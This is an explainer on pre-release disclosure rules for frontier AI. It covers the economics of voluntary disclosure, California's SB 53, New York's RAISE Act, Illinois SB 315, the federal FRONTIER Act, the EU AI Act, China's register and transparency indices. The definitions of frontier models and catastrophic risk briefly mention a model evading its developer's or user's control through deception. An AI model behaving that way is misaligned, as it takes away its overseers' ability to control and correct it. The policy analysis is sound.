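# Public Disclosure Before the Release of Frontier AI Systems: What to Verify, What to Publish and Whether It Informs Anyone

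## What is a public disclosure regime for frontier AI, and what is it for?

A public disclosure regime for frontier AI is a set of rules under which a public body publishes verified facts about an AI developer and its new system before the system becomes generally available. The body releases the facts to everyone at the same time, in neutral language. No government appears to run a complete regime like this. Most current laws leave developers to publish their own documents.

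The rules would cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines them as foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. The word "could" matters because a regulator has to decide whom the rules cover before anyone has tested the model. Several US laws therefore use training compute as a proxy, since a developer can measure it in advance. They count a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

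A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model. Release means making the model available outside that company, for example through a chatbot or an interface for other firms' software, or by posting the model's files online. Laws often call this deployment.

Before releasing a model, a developer runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, including dangerous tasks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. A safety framework is the developer's standing account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from all its models, while a system card describes one model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. In the April 2025 card for o3 and its sibling o4-mini, OpenAI warned that the models were close to giving novices meaningful help with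 known biological threats. Newer cards also include outsiders' findings. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

### Five choices

Any disclosure regime has to settle what goes into the record, who checks it, who publishes it, who receives it and when. In a public disclosure regime, a standard list fixes the contents, a verifier checks them, and a public body publishes them to everyone before release. With a system card, the developer picks the contents, does most of the checking and publishes the result. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to telling the public the scope of testing, the results in each risk category it tracks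 and its reasons for deploying, but lets it redact or summarise results to protect intellectual property or safety. Anthropic has proposed rules that would require large developers to publish a card at the time of deployment, with some redaction, but the developer would still be the publisher.

If developers give the same facts only to officials, the arrangement is confidential reporting rather than public disclosure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes public documents such as system cards from the private periodic reports that new laws require. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (ARI, 2026), a policy blueprint, proposes that developers tell the federal government in confidence how far they have automated their own research. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, goes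 further towards secrecy. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the order called for a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. Nothing requires the reviewing group to tell the public how it assesses the models, and by August the White House was saying that it would keep the framework itself secret.

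Approval, or licensing, is different again because it gives somebody the power to block a release. Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting of this sort in *Check Before Launch*, and the US government has already come close to it. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until the administration gave a "green light" in July 2026. An outside check does not by itself amount to approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law could not block a deployment.

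A disclosure regime leaves the decision to release with the developer. Its influence comes from what readers do with the record. But if a model can't be released until the record is complete, the publisher can block the release by never finishing it. To keep the decision with the developer, the regime needs a deadline for the publisher as well as for the developer.

### Verified, neutral and equally open to all

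A verified fact is one that somebody independent of the developer has checked against the underlying evidence and could have found false. It must therefore be a specific claim, such as "The model completed 12 of 40 tasks in this test", rather than "Our model is safe", which no result would contradict. Readers also need to know the terms on which the checker worked, and a score published under an outside evaluator's name without those terms does not count as verified, even if it is correct. Bommasani and colleagues ask how long and how deeply the evaluator had access to the model, whether the developer paid the evaluator, and what the evaluator was free to disclose. They cite the research group Epoch's pre-release assessment of o3 on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, as an incident that showed the need for firm norms on these points.

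Neutral presentation means using the same measures and vocabulary for every developer and attaching no recommendation. A September 2025 evaluation from CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, did not meet this standard. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that the centre compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's official announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, put the verdict in its title. According to SCMP's *Tech war*, the report called Chinese models "adversary AI". TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* quotes the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Even if every measurement in the evaluation is sound, readers who distrust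 the US government have a reason to discount them all, while readers who trust it receive a conclusion along with the facts.

Equal access means that only the developer, the verifier and the publisher see the record before the public does. CAISI's DeepSeek report met this condition because anyone could read it, but the centre's handling of its assessments in 2026 did not. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, while the centre went on testing models and working with other agencies. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* later reported, citing two former officials, that staff at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Part of the government could therefore learn results that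 were unavailable to the public. AP compares the centre with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and shares the data with the public.

### Who would use the record, and for what

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) says that governments, researchers, businesses and the public all need reliable information about how companies develop, evaluate and deploy frontier AI. These groups would not all need the same information.

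A person choosing between two AI products needs a few comparable facts, in plain words, shown with each product. This can be hard to arrange because a foundation model may sit inside an application whose users don't know it is there. Even well-written disclosures can't let people avoid every risk through their choice of product. If a model could help somebody build a weapon, a user who picks a safer chatbot is still just as exposed to that danger. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point when they distinguish AI from seat belts and tobacco, on the grounds that individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's society-wide effects.

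Investors and business customers can use more detail. An investor wants to know about anything that might cost the company money later, such as a failed test, a serious incident or a safeguard on which the release depends. A firm that builds a medical or banking product on the model needs to know which risks the developer has dealt with and which are left to the firm. Both need the record to identify the exact model version and to be updated when that version changes. Governments need the same facts for due diligence when they buy AI systems.

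Disclosure also serves citizens, who may never use the product but want to hold the company, and the officials who oversee it, to account. They need a record that sets what the developer committed to in its safety framework beside what the tests found, what the developer decided and why. The record should also name the verifier and list what the verifier could not examine, and old entries should stay available because accountability usually comes late. Journalists, academics and civil society groups would do most of this reading on other people's behalf. Bommasani and colleagues argue that such groups are often the first to identify technological harms, and mainly for this reason they prefer publication to private reporting in many cases. For severe risks, accountability seems to be the most important purpose of disclosure, because it does not depend on the reader being a customer.

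### Why silence might be expected to cure itself

In 1981, two economists independently argued that disclosure doesn't need to be required by law. Hotz and Xiao summarize the implication as being that concern about poorly informed consumers is misplaced as long as sellers can verifiably disclose quality at negligible cost.

Grossman (1981) explained the idea with boxes of apples in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many and may stay silent but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer can infer that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer infers that the box is empty. Because buyers expect the worst quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed, the seller does best by disclosing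 everything. This holds even if the seller is a monopolist whom the buyer will never meet again.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion using a "persuasion game". A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport it. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect withholding, the buyer's equilibrium strategy is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is full disclosure.

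An example with five developers illustrates the mechanism, which economists call unravelling. Their models have risk levels from 1 (developer A, the safest) to 5 (developer E). Customers know the five levels but not which developer has which, and they pay less for models they expect to be riskier. Any developer can prove its level for free. Customers assume that each developer that stays silent has the average of the levels not yet disclosed.

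| Still silent | Risk that customers assume | Who gains most by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 3.0 | A, at level 1 |
| B, C, D, E | 3.5 | B, at level 2 |
| C, D, E | 4.0 | C, at level 3 |
| D, E | 4.5 | D, at level 4 |
| E | 5.0 | Nobody |

Even if regulators only punish lies, each developer that discloses makes those still silent look worse, until readers can learn as much from E's silence as they would from a disclosure.

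When disclosure is costly, some developers stay silent. Smith credits the standard treatment of this case to Verrecchia (1983) in the lecture notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets*. Suppose that proving its risk level costs a developer the equivalent of 0.6 risk points, in testing fees or in secrets that rivals learn. A, B and C still disclose. D stays silent because disclosing would improve its standing by only 0.5, so customers can no longer tell D from E. If the cost rises to 1.2, C stays silent too. The silent developers are the riskiest, the ones a reader most needs to tell apart.

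Customers may also not know whether a developer has anything to disclose, a case that Smith's notes trace to Dye (1985). Suppose a developer's level is equally likely to be any of the five, and there is an even chance that it has run the tests. If it stays silent only when it has not tested, or has tested and found a 4 or a 5, a customer who reasons correctly will estimate a silent developer's level at about 3.4. That is better than either bad result, so a developer that finds a 4 or a 5 benefits from staying silent. This may be the most troublesome case for AI, since a developer can often decide not to run a test. It is also an argument for a standard list of facts with a visible blank wherever one is missing, because Milgrom's buyer has to be able to notice the gap.

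If nobody can check the claims, the argument fails because all five developers announce level 1 and readers learn nothing from the announcements. For such cases, Grossman proposes a warranty against breakdown, which works when failure is easy to observe afterwards. It works poorly if the failure is a catastrophe that causes more damage than the seller could pay for.

Customers also have to read the disclosures, or A gains nothing by making one. If they read the disclosures but ignore what is missing, they will keep rating every silent developer at the average of 3, and D and E will be better off staying silent as long as that continues.

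Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, observed that last failure in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, a receiver then acted, and both were asked what they believed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling stopped partway. How much each sender withheld closely matched how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average, so withholding was not a mistake. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information.

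A game like this is very different from a pension fund reading a system card, and professional readers may do better. But the condition about feedback fits frontier AI well, because severe failures are rare and a customer who wrongly ignores a missing test will usually not find out. An article on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

### The California Report

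California had to decide whether voluntary disclosure was enough. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that aimed in part to make developers' safety practices more transparent, and asked three scholars to lead a report on how the state should govern frontier AI. The June 2025 report did not argue for any particular bill. It recommended a principle of "trust but verify", under which developers would tell the public about their models, since they know them best, and others would be able to check what they said.

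Developers still left much undisclosed in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues cite that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures against those risks and 15% for the effects of models in use. The scores are two years old and cannot show which of the conditions for unravelling had failed, but pressure from customers had evidently not been strong enough to close the gaps.

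The historical case for disclosure rests on industries that withheld what they knew. Strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The compulsory warning introduced in 1966 was a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and the companies had lobbied to keep it that short. Much of what they knew came out through litigation, which ended in a 1998 settlement with estimated payments of $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. Energy companies acted similarly. A 1968 report commissioned by their trade association linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas, and ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative.

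The tobacco and oil histories support verification more than disclosure as such. Both industries made many public statements, and the 1966 cigarette warning was itself a mandatory disclosure, though a feeble one. The cases are also judged with hindsight, and Bommasani and colleagues say that they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have published safety frameworks. The tobacco and oil companies had evidence of the harms in their files, but AI developers often may not, and a duty to publish what they know reveals nothing about a risk they never tested for. The report accepts this and calls for legal protection for outside researchers who test models.

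The report answers the usual objections by arguing that the industry is far from the point where more openness would require sacrificing something else. It says companies already produce much of the information for internal use, can publish what their competitors already know with little harm to trade secrets, and can describe risks in general terms without revealing specific weaknesses to attackers. Some of this is plausible, but the report does not measure whether its central claim is true. A year later, the US government decided to stop CAISI's public reports amid rising concern about models capable of cyberattacks, which suggests that at least some officials now see a trade-off between openness and security.

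According to the report, verified disclosure would also start a "race to the top", in which a developer with weak practices stands out and attracts scrutiny. This is the unravelling argument with a verifier added, and it still depends on readers noticing the weak practices. Bommasani and colleagues take seriously the charge of "transparency washing", that companies could publish a great deal and change nothing. They propose, in part, deciding in advance how people will analyse the disclosures and which decisions will depend on them.

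## What must be published before release under current law?

In September 2025, three months after the California Report came out, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which cites the report in its findings. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy much of SB 53's wording. All three laws require a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of release, but none requires a public body to check that report or publish its own findings. Public bodies in the EU and China, and the OECD, have a larger role in publishing, but they mostly publish the names of models or companies' own answers to a questionnaire.

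### The report that three states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning counts towards the total. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, use the same thresholds.

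The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some of its duties start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

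All three laws call the document a transparency report. For an ordinary frontier developer it must contain:

- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

Most of this information would appear on a product page anyway, and none of it concerns what the model can do or how it might fail. A company that trains a model above the compute threshold but earns less than $500 million a year can therefore comply without publishing any test results.

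A large developer must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results of those assessments, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to meet its own safety framework. Only Illinois requires the summaries to be in a machine-readable format.

These laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The mandatory part of the report therefore does not cover questions that hospitals or parents may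 have, such as how often the model invents a drug dose or how it talks to teenagers.

The California Legislature cited uneven existing disclosures as one reason for the law and declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. The law makes reporting mandatory but does little to standardise it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and simply has developers explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Two companies could test for biological risk with different methods, report the results on different scales and both comply. The duty to describe outside evaluators is just as loose, since a developer does not have to state the terms on which an evaluator worked, which Bommasani and colleagues wanted readers to know.

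A developer can also satisfy the requirement by including the information in a larger document, such as a system card. For companies that already publish long cards, the laws mainly make an existing practice mandatory. This has some value because a company can no longer drop the practice when a rival is about to release first. But the laws require far less than a good system card contains.

### The safety framework behind the report

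The four summaries describe assessments that the developer made under its safety framework. California and New York require every large developer to publish this framework, and Illinois will do so from January 2028. It must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer would regard a capability as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of third parties, the security of unreleased model weights (the files that hold what the model has learned) and the risks of using the model inside the company. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which may prove more demanding.

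The developer chooses the thresholds. If it later makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer could relax a threshold on the first of the month, release a model under the relaxed threshold on the tenth, and publish the revised framework and justification on the thirtieth. The transparency report would be due on the tenth, but readers might not yet have the revised framework they need to interpret it.

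In all three states, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework violates the law. This makes the framework's commitments binding, but it also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep them vague. The laws do little to prevent this, because they specify which subjects a framework must address but let the developer decide the level of protection.

The Illinois statute does not delay the start of the transparency report requirement, so the duty appears to begin when the law takes effect in January 2027. For the first year, large developers will have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This probably matters little in practice, because California and New York will require a framework from the same companies.

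### "Before, or concurrently with"

The report is due "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A developer can therefore publish the report at the same moment it releases the model, and nobody outside the company is entitled to read the report earlier. Customers can still consult it before signing a contract, but a critic who notices a missing test on launch day is too late to affect the launch.

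Under these laws, deployment includes letting any third party use the model, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. On a plain reading, a private preview for a few paying customers is a deployment, so the report is due then, not at the general launch. Sending the model to an outside laboratory for testing is not a deployment, and neither is use inside the company, however extensive. Large developers report the catastrophic risks of internal use to state officials in confidence, normally every three months.

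Developers also have some control over when an update triggers a new report. Each large developer must state in its framework how it determines that a model has changed enough to require one. The laws contain no threshold of their own, such as a given rise in a test score, so a company that updates a model every few weeks could set a high one.

California has a stricter timing rule for documentation about training data. An existing law, AB 2013, requires developers to post this documentation before each release of a generative AI system to Californians, according to the legislative summary at the head of SB 53. As the summary describes it, the law has no compute threshold, and it does not address dangerous capabilities. But it shows that a legislature can require developers to publish before release, without letting them publish on the day instead.

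### What a developer may leave out

Each state lets a developer redact its documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

This rule is useful because a labelled redaction lets readers see that something is missing. But a large developer only has to publish a summary of its assessments. If it leaves an awkward result out of the summary altogether, there may be no redaction to justify. The omission might violate the ban on misleading statements, but somebody would first have to find out about it.

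None of the state laws requires the developer to routinely send the state an unredacted copy. Officials who doubt a redaction would have to seek the original through an investigation.

### Enforcement without routine checking

California can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In each state, only the attorney general can bring the case. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. Paying the penalty could cost a developer less than delaying a release to run another round of tests.

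These penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer is legally required to publish the seven basic facts, but none of the three laws imposes a civil penalty if it doesn't.

The ban on false statements is probably the strongest incentive to tell the truth. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and large developers may not mislead about compliance with their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The public has to rely on an attorney general to enforce the ban. The attorney general may learn of a false claim from an accident or from an employee, since the California and Illinois laws protect certain staff who report dangers or violations. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according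 to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. How much the unit can verify will depend on its staff and on what it chooses to investigate.

Illinois goes further by requiring large developers, from January 2028, to hire an independent third-party auditor every year to check their compliance with the law's transparency provisions. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted documents, but the developer may set conditions, such as requiring the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without copying them. The audit report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls and explain what the auditor reviewed and how.

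Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the full report. This is the only provision in the three laws that routinely makes an outsider's findings public. The auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The audit is also yearly, so a model might be on sale for most of a year before an auditor examines the process behind it. The developer redacts and publishes the report itself, and under the Illinois law even the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive redacted copies.

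### The lists that New York and Illinois will publish

New York and Illinois will each publish a list of large frontier developers. From January 2027, these developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement that gives their business names, addresses, contacts and owners. A privately held company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, and anyone who held one in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, so most will name no one. Operating without a current statement can cost $1,000 a day.

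Both laws require the state to publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. It is unclear whether the list will include ownership information. The statutes exclude only the contact details, which could mean that officials may publish the rest, but the requirement itself is for a list of developers. Even with ownership information, the list would have no entries for individual models.

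Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT, runs the scheme, and the companies share its costs. Two features could bring New York closer to a public disclosure regime. A clause in the New York State Senate's text lets DIGIT consider further publication requirements by regulation, for instance on what happened after a serious incident. There is also a new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million. The Paypers reports that it will independently evaluate the safety, security and operation of advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. If the centre tested models before release and published its findings, New York would have most of what such a regime needs, but the RAISE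 Act does not require the centre to do either.

### The FRONTIER Act

There is no federal equivalent of these laws. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and mostly about measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

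The main bill before the House is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of the five was Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The July text, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), borrows heavily from state laws. It would require a transparency report before or at deployment, a published safety framework, an annual compliance audit with a redacted public report, and a public list of registered developers.

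The federal bill classifies developers differently from the state laws. A developer is large if, over the previous three years, it had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is very large if its revenues were above $5 billion and its spending was at least $10 billion. A laboratory that has raised a lot of money but sold almost nothing would escape the upper tier of the state laws, and the federal bill is better designed to cover it.

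The bill would make the transparency report more useful. Every frontier developer, including those below the large tier, would have to include risk assessments and their results. A developer that redacts its report would have to send the unredacted version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so at least one official could see whether the redaction was justified. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, so publishing a report 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. In California, the maximum would be $1 million if a court treated the delay as a single violation.

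Other parts of the bill are weaker than state law. The bill bars a developer from *knowingly* making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression in the report, and knowledge is hard to prove. It also adds "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the permitted grounds for redaction, which could cover much of what readers want to know about safeguards. A developer that supplies a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons may also delay publication until the model's first ordinary deployment, if it gives the report to the Under Secretary.

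The bill's most original requirement is that each very large developer retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private verifier licensed by the government. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are *adequate*, which is harder to judge than compliance, the auditor's concern. It would report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions publication of the redacted audit report but not of the IVO's assessments. The bill does provide for rules on redactions under the IVO section, so some public version may be intended. In any case, a six-monthly assessment would coincide with a model's release only by chance.

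The July bill would also prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a wider discussion draft from the same two sponsors would have also covered California's training-data law. Whether the FRONTIER Act would increase disclosure thus depends on what a state would otherwise have done. The act would add a federal regulator and a second kind of verifier, but it would stop New York from using its power to require more disclosure.

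That bargain has since changed. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline under which more protective state laws would survive. Its *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that the outline would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. The full text had not appeared by the end of November.

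As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed the bill. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That probably helps the version that leaves state laws in force, although Trump can still veto it.

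Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the text in October. According to The Next Web that month, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic has promised to revise that wording.

### The European Union

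The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose AI models and adds duties for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models.

The only document the Act requires nearly every provider to publish is a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers fill in a European Commission template, listing the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains. The standard form makes the summaries easier to compare than American transparency reports. But they mainly interest copyright holders and people whose data the model may have been trained on, and they contain no safety results.

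The Act also requires the Commission, a public authority, to publish an up-to-date list of the models it classifies as having systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, so a model could in principle be listed before release. But the Act sets no date for the first list, and it is unclear whether the Commission has published one. Readers would learn from the list that a model is in the higher category, but not how it performed in any test.

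Developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory gives the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, a full report on each model with systemic risk by the time the model reaches the market, including its test results, risk assessment and safeguards. The signatory publishes a summary, with sensitive material removed, only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office therefore receives much of what a public record would need, but the code does not require it to check the reports and publish its conclusions.

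The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine providers began on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, a hundred times the highest penalty per violation in New York or Illinois.

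### China and the OECD

China requires companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion, which include most chatbots, before offering them to the public. Each company submits a security assessment, largely about prohibited content, which officials review. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, then publishes the name, company, region and registration date of each registered service, in batches.

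This scheme has an official check, a public list and registration before launch, so on paper it comes close to the model. The list shows only which services passed, without scores or an account of what the officials examined, so a reader can't tell a service that passed easily from one that barely did. Readers also learn little from a long list of registered services about the few most capable models among them. Because registration works as a permit too, the scheme is better described as approval with a published register.

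Since 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run a website where companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI. The questions cover subjects such as risk assessment, security and governance, and anyone can read the answers side by side. Companies do not have to take part, and the OECD does not verify their answers. The answers describe a company's general practices rather than a particular model, and the company does not have to update them when it releases a new model.

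### The regimes compared

In the regimes described here, no public body publishes verified findings about a model's capabilities, risks or safeguards before release. China's regulator checks services in advance but publishes only that they are registered. The EU's classification of a model as posing systemic risk is an official finding, but it gives very little information. Illinois will have an independent party check a developer's compliance, and the redacted findings will be published yearly on the developer's own website.

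| Regime | What the public gets | Who checks it | Who publishes it | What officials get besides | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Basic facts on each model; large developers add risk summaries and a framework | Nobody routinely; attorney general can sue | Developer | Confidential summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports | Model report before or at release |
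| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, plus a list of large developers | Nobody routinely; attorney general can sue | Developer; state office for the list | As in California, plus ownership statements | Model report before or at release |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report; framework and audit from 2028 | Independent auditor, for compliance only | Developer; state agency for the list | As in New York | Model report before or at release; audit yearly |
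| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text, not passed | Model report, framework, redacted audit report, list of large developers | Auditor for compliance; licensed IVO for adequacy at very large developers | Developer; Commerce Department for the list | Unredacted reports; IVO assessments | Model report before or at release; audit yearly; IVO at least every six months |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Training-data summary; list of systemic-risk models; sometimes a safety summary | AI Office can review and enforce | Developer; Commission for the list | Full model report from signatories of the code | Training summary and full report by market release; no deadline for the first list |
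| China's register | Names of registered services | Officials, before registration | Internet regulator | Company's security assessment | Registration before public launch; names in batches |
| OECD questionnaire | Companies' answers on general practices | Nobody | OECD | Nothing further | Not tied to release |

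## How complete and stable is what developers publish themselves?

Developers write most of the documents that these laws require, so readers depend on what each company includes and whether it discloses changes. Several outside groups have tried to measure this. Most count the items a document covers, and none can tell whether its contents are true.

### What companies leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measurement of what developers publish, and the third edition of the index that the California Report cited. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern the inputs to a model (such as data and computing power), 30 the model itself and 36 its use after release. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information,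 which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Among the best-known frontier developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. IBM's result shows that a company can answer nearly every question. But IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, so it probably had fewer secrets worth protecting than a frontier developer.

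Companies disclosed the least about training data, earning on average 15% of the points for describing its size, languages and content. They averaged 25% for data about how people use the model, 26% for computing power and its environmental effects, and 29% for the model's impact. They averaged 69% for acceptable-use policies, which they need anyway for legal reasons.

The indicators about testing matter most for a public record, and here companies disclosed results much more readily than the means of checking them:

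| What the company disclosed about its flagship model | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Capability results, at release | 12 |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Risk results, at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |

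The last row weakens the first, because a model that saw the test questions in training may score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure, and readers cannot tell. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers disclose more about capabilities than risks because good capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could help somebody sue. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes a similar imbalance across 100 model cards, where technical categories appeared more than 90% of the time and safety-critical ones often less than 50%.

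A company can score high on the index without being open about safety. Every indicator counts equally, so disclosing water use adds as much to the total as disclosing risk results. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72 overall and OpenAI 35, yet OpenAI earned 60% of the points on risks and Writer 40%.

European law has begun to produce more information about training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Luna, had a published summary while another, Sol, did not. It also found that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits. Some of the missing summaries may not be due yet, because older models have until August 2027, as Kieran Maynard (2026) points out, but GPT-5.6 is too recent to qualify for that deadline. Maynard adds that the figures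 in the summaries are unaudited and that the size bands are too broad to compare how much data different companies used.

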